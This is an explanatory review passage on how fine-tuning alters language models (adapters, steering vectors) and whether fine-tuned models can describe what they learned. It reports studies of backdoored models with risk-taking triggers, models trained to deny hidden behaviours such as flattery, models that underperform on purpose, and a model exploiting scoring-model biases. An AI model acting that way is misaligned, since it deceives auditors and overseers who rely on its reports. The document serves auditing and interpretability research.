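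It is also unclear how the model connects German to "Pangolin". The researchers describe two possibilities. The model might first infer a description ("answers in German") and then look up which chatbot it fits. Or training on the descriptions might have given the name and the behaviour similar internal representations, so that German text activates the name directly. The second possibility is much like the resemblance between Raul and Anna. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written the German answers, or whether the model is named after an amphibian, could distinguish the two, because association alone would not be enough to answer either question.

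## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Whether GPT-4o reaches the name Pangolin through a description or by association depends on what training changed inside it. Researchers can examine such changes directly when a model's weights are public. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* makes the most specific proposal, that fine-tuning often does little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues think this is enough to explain why a model can name what it learned.

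### What an adapter adds

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers *x*, its input activations, by a matrix of weights W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W. A LoRA adapter leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here *h* is the layer's output and α is a scaling constant the researcher picks. The rank, *r*, is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and a low rank keeps the adapter small. If *x* and *h* each have 4,096 entries, W has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 64 has 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 weights, and one of rank 1 has 8,192.

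Writing out the product shows what the adapter can do:

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

Each *b* is a column of B, a fixed list of numbers that we can treat as a direction. Each *a* is a row of A, and the single number *a·x* sets how much of that direction to add for this input. An adapter of rank 64 can mix 64 directions in different proportions for every input, while an adapter of rank 1 has only one direction. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, therefore describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

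An ordinary steering vector has a fixed weight. The researcher adds *m* times a vector *v* at a chosen layer, whatever the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant *b* that many layers add to their output anyway:

h = Wx + b + mv

If an adapter's addition points in the same direction for every input, then (α/r)BAx = c(x)v, where only the number c(x) varies. If c(x) doesn't need to vary either, a researcher can replace the adapter with a constant vector *mv* and get the same behaviour. Training on thousands of examples of an unnamed function would then have the same effect as adding that one vector.

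### Forty additions in one direction

Wang and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used tasks from the earlier experiments, including risky and safe choices, a hidden city and a function with a codename. They added rank-64 adapters only to the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token's activations separately. Some models had adapters on every layer and others on a single layer.

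To see what a single-layer adapter adds, they compared the layer's output with and without it at the last 20 tokens of two texts. One text was a training example. The other was a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before the Battle of Trafalgar, which has nothing to do with any of the tasks. This gave 40 difference vectors per task, and they measured how closely each pair lined up:

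cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 of zero. Nearly all of the 780 pairs had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1, so the adapter used essentially one direction, although it had room for 64. The sign doesn't matter because c(x) can be negative. For example, if *v* is (2, 1), the additions (6, 3) and (−4, −2) have a cosine similarity of −1 but lie on the same line.

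Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vector the adapter adds might be long at a codename and close to zero at "Nelson". To test whether adding the same vector everywhere would be enough, the researchers extracted one vector from each adapter. They used either the first principal component of the 20 difference vectors from one text, the direction along which the vectors vary most, or the average of the vectors after scaling each to length 1. They then added the extracted vector to an unmodified model. For the function 3x + 2, the model could report the function when they added the vector at an early layer, though less well than with the adapter and with more variation between runs.

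The researchers also trained a vector from scratch on the same data, without an adapter. These vectors matched or outperformed the adapters on risk, cities and functions. For cities and functions, though, the researchers chose by hand where the vector would act, adding it only at the codename's tokens, whereas an adapter has to learn when to act.

The test is easier than the original function experiment in two ways. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model's most likely next token was the right one, which is closer to multiple choice than to writing a definition. They also report results for one function or city at a time. An adapter that made 3x + 2 a more likely answer after any text, even the Trafalgar passage, might pass the test. Asking about a codename that never appeared in training would detect this, but the study doesn't include that control. One direction also can't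 be enough for a model that learns 19 functions at once, as GPT-3.5 did. That model would need something like one direction per name and a way to switch between them.

### Why one layer worked and all layers failed

The best layer for a single adapter was layer 2 for 3x + 2, layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 22 for risk. For risk, an adapter on one of layers 20 to 30 did about as well as adapters on every layer. For functions and the hidden city, the model could report almost nothing it had learned when every layer had an adapter, but a single adapter worked well at early and middle layers. GPT-3.5 had particular trouble defining 3x + 2, so the single-layer result is better than one might expect, even allowing for the easier question format.

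Training more weights therefore made the self-report worse, and Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Atkinson and colleagues suggest, from their Qwen3 preference experiments, that where a model stores what it learned matters. They deleted the adapter of their 32-billion-parameter model a few layers at a time, once at the training stage when its reports were poor and again when they were good. When the reports were good, the deletions took effect 5 to 6 layers earlier, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the network.

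Their estimates of each layer's importance show the same thing. In models that reported accurately, layer 38 of 64 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In models that reported inaccurately, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Atkinson and colleagues think that a model can use a preference stored at layer 49 to make a choice, but that the processing needed to put it into words happens in earlier layers.

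They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences after they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. A separate check suggested that the improvement was not due to training fewer weights. They don't know why preferences drift to earlier layers during longer training, and they caution that they studied only one simple kind of preference.

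Overfitting and late storage may be the same problem. An adapter on a late layer can turn a codename and an input directly into the right output, which helps only in the training format, whereas an adapter on an early layer has to produce something that later layers can use. If they are the same problem, a test of self-report partly measures the fine-tuning method, and models may have failed to describe the hidden subtraction partly because of where training stored it.

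### A pointer to something the model already knows

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". Before fine-tuning, the model already represents concepts such as Tokyo, caution or dividing by four, and many parts of the network use those representations. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the right representation. The network then processes the codename for Tokyo much as it processes the word "Tokyo", so it can name the country and the local food although no training example mentioned either.

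This would also explain why training arrives at such a solution. A push towards Paris improves the answers to all questions about City 50337 at once, whereas storing a distance separately improves only one. Each step of training follows the change that reduces errors fastest, so a shared improvement has an advantage over thousands of separate ones. This argument is plausible but not proven, and Wang and colleagues leave open when training finds the simple solution.

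The hypothesis fits the case of Ankara and Istanbul. If training works by pointing the model to an existing concept, it is easier to point the model to a famous city that it represents strongly than to a less famous neighbour.

A model may need no special ability to examine itself to report correctly what a codename stands for. Once fine-tuning makes the codename behave like "Tokyo", asking what it stands for is much like asking what Tokyo is. The answer would be faithful, since the same vector produces both the model's distance estimates and the name. But the model can only answer with a concept it had before fine-tuning, and if none fits exactly, it will give the nearest one.

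### Vectors that don't resemble the concept

If training points a codename at a known concept, there is an obvious guess about what the vector should be:

v = (average activation for "London") − (activation for "City 12345")

The obvious vector to add to the codename's activation is the difference between it and the activation for London. Wang and colleagues also computed such vectors for functions, using names like `divide_by_four`. These obvious vectors worked well at early layers, but the vectors learned in training had very low cosine similarity with them. A function's learned vector was no closer to its own obvious vector than to those of other functions. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in their random starting points, gave vectors that barely resembled one another.

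This looks bad for the hypothesis, but it may not be. The later layers may respond to only a small part of a vector and ignore the rest. Suppose two learned vectors share a useful part of length 1, and each also has a useless part of length 5 that points in a random direction. Their cosine similarity would be about

1 / (1² + 5²) = 1/26 ≈ 0.04

although both would have the same effect on the model.

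Research on a different behaviour suggests that most of a vector's entries do contribute little to its effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests, and could remove 85–96% of a vector's entries while keeping most of its effect. Vectors made by different methods also shared some of the entries that mattered. To test whether this applies to codenames, researchers would have to add two dissimilar vectors for the same function and check whether the activations become alike a few layers later. Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

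The logit lens is one way to try to read the vectors as words. It applies the model's final matrix, which normally turns activations into a score for every possible next token, directly to the vector. For a model trained on safe choices, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, along with the unrelated "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the top tokens included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which have no clear connection to Japan, and the function vectors were no more readable.

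The lens assumes that the vector reaches the end of the network roughly unchanged. This is more plausible for the risk vector, at layer 22, than for the 3x + 2 vector, at layer 2, which still has most of the network to pass through. Cheng and colleagues got around this problem for refusal vectors by examining their effect on attention, the mechanism by which one token takes in information from earlier ones. One part of attention determines which tokens the information comes from, and another determines what is copied from them. The refusal vectors worked mainly through the copying part, and its output contained recognisable concepts even when the vector itself was unreadable. The same analysis of the Tokyo vector could show whether concepts related to Japan appear later in the network, but nobody seems to have done it.

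A vector can also improve a model's performance without representing any concept, so even if fine-tuning amounts to one vector, the model may have no concept to name. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors on reasoning tasks, and the vectors accounted for a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. One vector, at the last layer, mostly made the model more likely to start its answer with words such as "To" and "Step".

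### The backdoor that the model couldn't report

In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. Both the adapters and the trained vectors learned this, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. But the models could not report that they had a backdoor, and they did worse than the original model on questions about it. The researchers point out that this doesn't show a vector is too simple to support such a report, because the adapters failed too.

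Surprisingly, the learned vector made the model take risks only when the trigger was present, even though the researchers added the same vector at the same position in every prompt. Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes what the model searches for among the earlier tokens when it processes the last one. If the trigger is in the prompt, this search retrieves information that favours risk, and otherwise it retrieves nothing relevant. When the researchers restored the original search pattern at every layer, the trigger stopped working.

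On this account, the vector contains an instruction about where to look, not a concept like "I have a backdoor", and the risky behaviour comes from the prompt and the vector together. A model can report that it has a backdoor only if it can work out what it would do with a trigger it hasn't been shown.

Work on injected concepts gives another reason to expect this failure. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated Lindsey's concept-injection test on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts, such as "bread", to test whether the model noticed an injection and could name the concept. Noticing and naming relied on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. It isn't surprising that a model says "bread" when a vector pushes it towards that concept. But to notice the vector, the model has to judge that its internal state doesn't fit the conversation, and it did so less than 32% of the time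 for 258 of the 500 concepts.

Asking what City 50337 is resembles the naming test, and asking whether a model has a backdoor resembles the noticing test. This is only an analogy, since the study used injected vectors and not fine-tuned models, but it matches the pattern in Wang's results. The study also found that some of the model's failures to report injected vectors come from habit. Removing the internal direction responsible for refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies having a backdoor may have learned to deny having internal states in general.

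### One vector for each habit

Bozoukov and colleagues went further in shrinking the adapter for the risk, insecure-code and Make Me Say tasks. Their minimal adapter, which had produced nearly the same self-reports as adapters on every layer, had a rank of 1. They then replaced it with a single vector, using Wang's two approaches of extracting one from the adapter and training one directly. The numbers are the percentages of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

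| Trained behaviour | Rank-1 adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 56 | 53 | 61 |

An adapter of rank 1 has only one direction, so a single direction necessarily describes what it adds. The table shows that the input-dependent number c(x) hardly matters. Replacing it with a constant lowered the results by 9 percentage points for insecure code and by 3 or fewer for the others.

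Bozoukov and colleagues also conclude that each behaviour has its own representation. Their transfer test supports this, because a vector for one behaviour rarely made a model claim the other. Two other results are weaker evidence. The cosine similarity between vectors for risk and for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, but Wang's vectors for the same function were also dissimilar. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the risk vectors, the models still described themselves as risk-takers at least 92% of the time. This was nearly bound to happen, because removing a component with a cosine of 0.27 leaves √(1 − 0.27²) ≈ 96% of a vector's length.

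If the representations are separate, a model's correct answer to one question about its habits is weak evidence that it will answer the next one correctly. For example, a model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking may still wrongly describe the code it writes.

### Asking a model what a new word means

The closest parallel to a codename is a word that exists only as a trained vector. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B new words by training only each word's embedding, as Shaki and colleagues had done with their ten items. Each training prompt ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for. The example answers for one word were a single sentence long, and those for another were full of flattery. Nothing in the training explained the words. Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model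 what each word meant.

To check the replies, they put the model's own description in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the trained behaviour came back:

score = (with description − untrained model) / (training examples − untrained model)

A score of 100% means the description changes the model's answers as much as the training examples required. The score is a good test of faithfulness because it depends on how the description affects the model, not on whether it sounds right to a person.

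| Trained behaviour | New word (%) | Full description (%) | Best one-word synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The full descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, averaging 83% against 92%. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they aren't purely Gemma's work. For the "like" word, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma using "like" a lot in its answers. If so, even the 32% overstates how well Gemma could describe the word.

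The one-word synonyms did much worse. For the "like" word, whose embedding the researchers had started from that of "single", Gemma wrongly offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the short-answer word, which they had started from "accurate", it wrongly offered "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These synonyms seem to describe the starting point better than what training added to it. A codename made of ordinary tokens also has a starting point, and this may be one way that certain names skewed GPT-3.5's definitions.

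Some synonyms worked without making sense to a person. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma's synonyms for the one-sentence word included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. So a self-report can predict a model's behaviour without helping a person understand it.

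### Known relations and new procedures

If fine-tuning mostly leads a model to use something it already represents, the model should be able to name relations it knows from pretraining but not procedures that are new to it. This is an inference from the hypothesis rather than a result from Wang and colleagues, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The successes with cities, simple functions and risk-taking fit this hypothesis well. So does the failure with Hot Square Capture, whose capture rule has no counterpart in the model that a vector could point to. But the models that had to subtract two numbers between two table lookups left the subtraction out of their explanations, even though subtraction is a familiar operation. The hypothesis could still hold if the model knows subtraction but not the three-step procedure. Without a rule for deciding in advance which combinations count as known,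 though, it could be made to fit any result. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 could define x − 1 but not x + 5.

The random preferences are the hardest case for the simple version, because they match no familiar type of character and the largest Qwen3 model still came to report them accurately. The hypothesis survives if a vector can combine known parts:

v = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω₅u₅

Here u₁ might stand for caring about floor area and u₂ for caring about ceiling height. This is plausible but untested. If it is right, models should be able to describe new mixtures of familiar ingredients but not new sequences of steps, which is close to what the experiments found.

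*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) reports the best controlled test of new entities, though it doesn't involve self-reports. Park trained a transformer from scratch on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, identifying the cities only by code numbers and never giving their coordinates. The model built an internal map that looked like the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them, along with some of the original data.

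After training on distances, the model could use the new cities only in distance questions, whereas distances and directions were enough for GPT-3.5 to answer questions about food in City 50337. City 50337 stood for Paris, which GPT-3.5 already knew about, while Park's model had no existing representation of the Atlantis cities. But training on angles between cities let the model use the Atlantis cities in all the other tasks. So fine-tuning can add something new to a model's existing knowledge if the data are of the right kind, and the strict version of the hypothesis, that training can only point to old concepts, is too strong. Park's model was far simpler than Gemma, though, and couldn't produce ordinary language.

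A fair test of the prediction would need to measure what the model knows before fine-tuning. Researchers could do this by adding each function's obvious vector to a codename in the original model and checking which functions it then reports correctly. If the hypothesis is right, these should be the functions it can report after fine-tuning on examples. A function with no common name would have no obvious vector, and the model should learn to compute it without being able to say what it is.

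Nobody seems to have tried the extraction method on the models that learned Hot Square Capture or the hidden subtraction either. If a single vector reproduced their play, even though the models gave false rules, then a simple change inside the model would not guarantee a correct self-report. If reproducing their play took many vectors that varied with the position on the board, that would support the idea that models can describe what they learned when one vector can hold it. Applying the method to a model that had learned 19 functions at once would show whether each function name has its own direction, and whether the directions for x + 5 and x − 1 differ in a way that explains why GPT-3.5 could define only one of them.

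## Training models to report what they learned

Most of the models discussed so far were not trained to describe what fine-tuning had taught them. Such training has had mixed results. GPT-3 hardly improved at stating rules after training on correct explanations, while GPT-4o became much better at reporting its preference weights after training on 50 correct reports. In both cases the researchers already knew the right answers for the model they were training, but someone trying to find out what is odd about a downloaded fine-tuned model would not.

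Newer methods avoid this problem by fine-tuning hundreds or thousands of copies of the same model, each with a behaviour the researchers chose, and then training one extra adapter that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. If the adapter generalises, it should also work on a copy whose behaviour nobody knows.

### One adapter for many copies

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. A "diff" is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. The procedure has six steps:

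1. Choose a behaviour, such as constantly referring to the NBA, and write down its description.
2. Tell a language model to act this way and collect its answers to 270 ordinary questions.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these questions and answers, leaving out the instruction, so that the copy learns the behaviour only from examples.
4. Repeat this with a different behaviour for each copy, then freeze the weights of all the copies.
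5. Add the same new adapter to every copy, ask each one "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust only the adapter until the answers match the descriptions.
6. Add the finished adapter to copies that played no part in step 5, and ask again.

Step 5 minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the original weights, Δᵢ is the change fine-tuning made to copy *i*, and A is the new adapter. The sum runs over the *n* copies, q is the question, yᵢ is the right description, and p is the probability that a model with all three sets of weights added together gives that description. If the basketball copy answers "NBA" with probability 0.01, it adds about 4.6 to the sum. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the copy adds only about 0.1.

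Every copy gets the same question and the same adapter, so any difference between their answers must come from Δᵢ. An adapter that made every copy answer "NBA" would do well on one copy and badly on the rest. This setup protects against lucky answers much as the shuffled-name baseline does, but only for copies that have something to report.

### Hidden topics and invented news

In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues hid each copy's topic behind a trigger. The basketball copy compared language models to star players only if the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. Another language model scored each guess at the topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

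| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the copy directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same, with the trigger in every question | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Ask the copy with the adapter added | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did as well as an investigator who had the secret trigger. It also worked on copies with a different kind of trigger, an invisible space character, and on copies fine-tuned with LoRA adapters of much higher rank. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a copy's weights, the score stayed high for Gemma (4.58) but fell to 2.75 for Qwen.

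Their second experiment is closer to the function and city tasks, because the copies had to piece together a fact that no training example stated. Each of 8,860 copies learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver. The instructions for generating the stories forbade any sentence that looked like the headline. When asked directly for the headline, the copies averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. With an adapter trained on this task, Qwen averaged 4.22 and Gemma 4.56.

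A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers asked each copy to write a story and had another model summarise it. The summaries scored 3.65 for Qwen and 4.11 for Gemma, so much of what the adapter reported was visible in the copies' ordinary output.

Some of the wrong headlines were about the right subject but got the relation backwards. In one case, officials in the stories took money from a library renovation to repair roads. The adapter's headline said that officials had delayed road repairs after redirecting the budget. The grader gave this 3 out of 5 for similarity, although it would lead a reader to believe the opposite about the roads.

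Neither adapter worked on the other task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on Qwen's news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on Qwen's topic copies. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety in their training data. They also trained an adapter to name the trigger instead of the topic, and it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Betley's backdoored models couldn't name their triggers either. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that checks a password against a scrambled version of it. Anyone reading the program can see what happens when the password is right, but not what the password is.

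### Models trained not to confess

*Introspection Adapters* applies the same idea to a much wider range of behaviours. The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories, mainly from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies mentioned tidal pools in every context, some introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and some played down fire risks. For most categories, the researchers generated the training answers by telling the original model to act out the behaviour, whereas Goel and colleagues had used a separate model, GPT-4o mini.

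They also added a second training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), to discourage invented reports. They held back 10% of the behaviours, let the adapter describe the copies with those behaviours, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10. Then they trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over those scoring at least 2 points lower. This raised the rate of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

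The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly promoting one country's interests. The models had also been trained to deny these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with one or more tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best of the other tools that look inside the model.

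This scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without examining the model. The investigation is open-ended, so the agent shouldn't have this list, but an auditor still learns little from the 59% figure about how far to trust a single guess.

The researchers also tried the adapter on three other groups of models that it had not trained on:

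| Models | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that comply with harmful requests written in cipher | Right behaviour among five guesses in 58% of attempts | Not reported |
| One that exploits 52 biases in the model that scored its training | Admitted 16 of the 52 | 2 without the adapter |
| Two that underperform on purpose | Claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers | 16% for misaligned models that don't |

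The descriptions of the cipher models mentioned harmful compliance but never the cipher. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. The model that exploited biases reported many separate habits but never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the scoring model, the aim behind all of them. A model that learned a hidden function could fail similarly by describing several of its outputs correctly without stating the rule that produces them.

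### Descriptions borrowed from the training set

The method's biggest weakness is false positives. When the researchers added the adapter to models that had none of the behaviours it was trained on, it tended to produce descriptions from its training set anyway. This happened most with the original, unmodified model. For one of the cipher models, the first of the five guesses was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a common false report from this adapter.

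This distorts even partly correct reports. Two of the models underperform on purpose, one in general and the other on tests of hacking skill. With the adapter, they mostly reported getting a certain type of question wrong unless the user supplied a password, which is how the underperforming copies in the adapter's training set behaved.

The rates in the table show how little one such answer proves. An answer that claims underperformance is 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1, times as likely from a model that does it as from one that doesn't. If one model in ten underperforms on purpose, the odds after one such answer are

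(1/9) × 2.1 ≈ 0.23

which is a probability of about 19%. Asking many questions would help if the false answers were independent, but an adapter that favours certain descriptions will repeat the same mistake. The researchers also had no harmless models to use as a control, and they say the two underperforming models might share some unrelated feature with the training copies.

The choice of training copies can change the answers considerably. Adding copies with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, cut the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report a harmful behaviour. GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "Istanbul" similarly biased its answers about Ankara, but the adapter's bias comes from the training meant to improve the reports.

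Narrower questions may reduce the problem. One adapter, trained partly on yes/no questions about whether the copy had a particular behaviour, answered more than 90% of such questions correctly. An auditor would still have to think of the behaviour before asking about it.

### Does the adapter draw out something the model already has?

*Introspection Adapters* concludes that the method brings out an ability the copies already have rather than teaching them a new one. The main evidence is that very small adapters work. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an adapter with one direction on one layer achieved 69% of the performance of a full adapter. Adding a constant vector at one layer made correct reports 2.4 times as frequent as with no adapter. But in the researchers' tests of model size, models without an adapter reported correctly less than 10% of the time. If the baseline was similar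 here, the rate with the vector was below 24%.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to a model that habitually added a caution label to every sentence. Even without the adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared partway through the network but faded before the last layers. With the adapter, they lasted to the end, and the model described its habit. This fits the claim, but a model that labels everything will activate such words simply because it is about to write a label. The adapter may have learned to turn a readiness to act into a description of the act, and one habit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

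Goel's results make the strong version of the claim harder to believe. The topic adapter for Qwen scored 1.60 with 18 training copies, which is not much better than no adapter, 3.24 with 72 copies and 4.49 with 582. If the copies could nearly describe themselves already, fewer examples might have been enough, although even a small adapter may need many examples to find the right setting. The trigger experiment is stronger evidence against the claim. Each copy must store its trigger somewhere, because it responds to the right code and ignores wrong ones, yet training on thousands of copies didn't produce a single correct report of a trigger.

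The evidence supports the narrower claim that an adapter can describe some of the behaviour a model already tends to produce. The researchers don't claim that their adapters give models introspection in Binder and colleagues' strict sense, which requires a model to have access to facts about itself that it couldn't get from its training data. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets the changed weights or only the activations that result from them.

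### Averaging copies to prevent memorisation

An adapter can also reach a low training loss by memorising which copy goes with which description. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reports this for an adapter trained on 520 of the Qwen3 copies from *Introspection Adapters*. After 300 training steps, it had trained on each copy about 18 times and its loss was below 0.01. Its performance on AuditBench peaked at about this point and then declined.

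Their solution is to make new copies by averaging the weights of existing ones:

Δ = λΔᵢ + (1 − λ)Δⱼ

Copies fine-tuned from the same model can often be averaged, and the result tends to show both behaviours, whereas averaging two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. With equal weights (λ = ½), a copy that keeps mentioning tidal pools and a copy that adds caution labels combine into one that does some of each. A language model then merges the descriptions of the two behaviours into a single sentence. This gave 16,778 extra training examples without fine-tuning more copies.

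When three-quarters of the training used averaged copies, the share of answers on AuditBench that correctly reported the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points. This compares each method at its best, averaged over six runs. Boëlle and colleagues describe the rise as a relative improvement of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%. These figures are lower than the 59% above because they count single answers rather than an agent's ten guesses.

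The gain fell to only 0.4 points for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from invented documents and then been trained not to confess using the more effective method. Boëlle and colleagues point out that averaging also can't add a kind of behaviour that none of the original copies has.

### Side effects that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers or the makers of the test models deliberately planted the behaviours. But fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. For example, training on customer-service conversations can make it more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. They gave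 1,523 safety-test prompts to each of these models and to the model it was fine-tuned from, and had a language model score how far each response complied with the harmful request.

The correct report depends on the difference in average score for a category such as fraud:

Δe = (average for the fine-tuned model) − (average for the original)

A positive value means the model became riskier. The target is therefore what the model does, whatever its makers meant to teach it, so this tests whether a report is faithful to that behavior.

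Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter to receive the original layer's output and the change made by fine-tuning as two separate inputs. On unseen models and unseen categories, the redesigned adapter averaged 41.3 across several accuracy measures, compared with 35.3 for an ordinary adapter and 36.8 for a probe trained on the model's activations. The fine-tuned models without an adapter scored 14.9, worse than random guessing at 25.6.

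Some of the results behind these averages are weak. For Gemma, the new adapter correctly said whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common answer from the training set. The probe beat both adapters on unseen categories for models that had appeared in training. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification scores alone don't show a practical advantage over a probe.

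Unlike the probe, an adapter can write a description of what changed. A language model compared the descriptions with ten reference reports and judged the new adapter's better than the ordinary adapter's in all six comparisons. Another language model had written those reports from the models' actual responses.

### Behaviours rather than functions

None of these studies fine-tunes copies of a model on hidden functions such as x + 5 and then tests whether an adapter can make the copies state functions that were not in the adapter's training data. None tests relations such as "smaller than" either. Two parts of the studies come close to such tests.

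One category in *Introspection Adapters* contains 98 copies that follow a rule of thumb, such as always buying the cheapest home. The researchers generated the examples by filling numbers into templates, so each rule is a simple function of those numbers. But the question to each copy described the task, which greatly narrows the possible answers. The training answers also included reasoning. Another model had removed explicit mentions of the rule, but hints may have remained.

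Boëlle and colleagues used 987 language tasks, including translation and finding the largest number in each of several lists, where the input [[5, 3], [2, 9, 8]] should give [5, 9]. They removed the definition of the task from the training data, so a copy had to learn it from examples, and then asked the copy what task it had learned. This is nearly the design of the original function experiment, except that the adapter had already seen descriptions of the 90 test copies' tasks in training. The adapter could match a new copy to one of 987 known descriptions, and never had to describe an unfamiliar task.

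With averaged copies, a small Gemma model scored between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5, depending on the settings. The grader gave a 4 to descriptions with the right operation but the wrong parameters, such as translating into Spanish instead of French. By that standard, "x + 2" would probably get a 4 as a description of x + 5.

A proper test would give each of several thousand copies of a model its own function. The researchers could train the adapter on most of the copies and hold back particular combinations, such as 3x + 2, and one entire type, such as remainders. They would then ask each held-back copy to define its function in code, and run that code. Copies with no hidden function would show how often the adapter produces a false report. By Goel's figures, the computing for 4,760 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 4B costs about $77, so cost needn't be a problem.

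### Keeping the rule in the prompt

Another approach changes a model's prompt instead of its weights. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* uses a method called GEPA, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a second model's system prompt (the standing instructions given before each task) to raise the second model's score. Because the second model's weights never change, any strategy it gains from this process must be in the prompt, where a person can read it.

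The researchers applied GEPA to tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The finished prompts described the cheating in plain language. Deleting those passages made the model behave better and preserved its legitimate gains, so the passages at least partly caused the cheating. This test doesn't work on a fine-tuned model's self-report, because deleting a sentence from the report doesn't change the model's behavior.

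Rewriting a prompt to fix its errors could uncover a hidden rule, such as that of the invented function *tavoke*, which doubles its input and subtracts 1. With the prompt "double the input", every answer would be 1 too high. A rewriting model that saw these errors could add "then subtract 1", which would raise the score to nearly 100%. The prompt would then contain a rule known to work.

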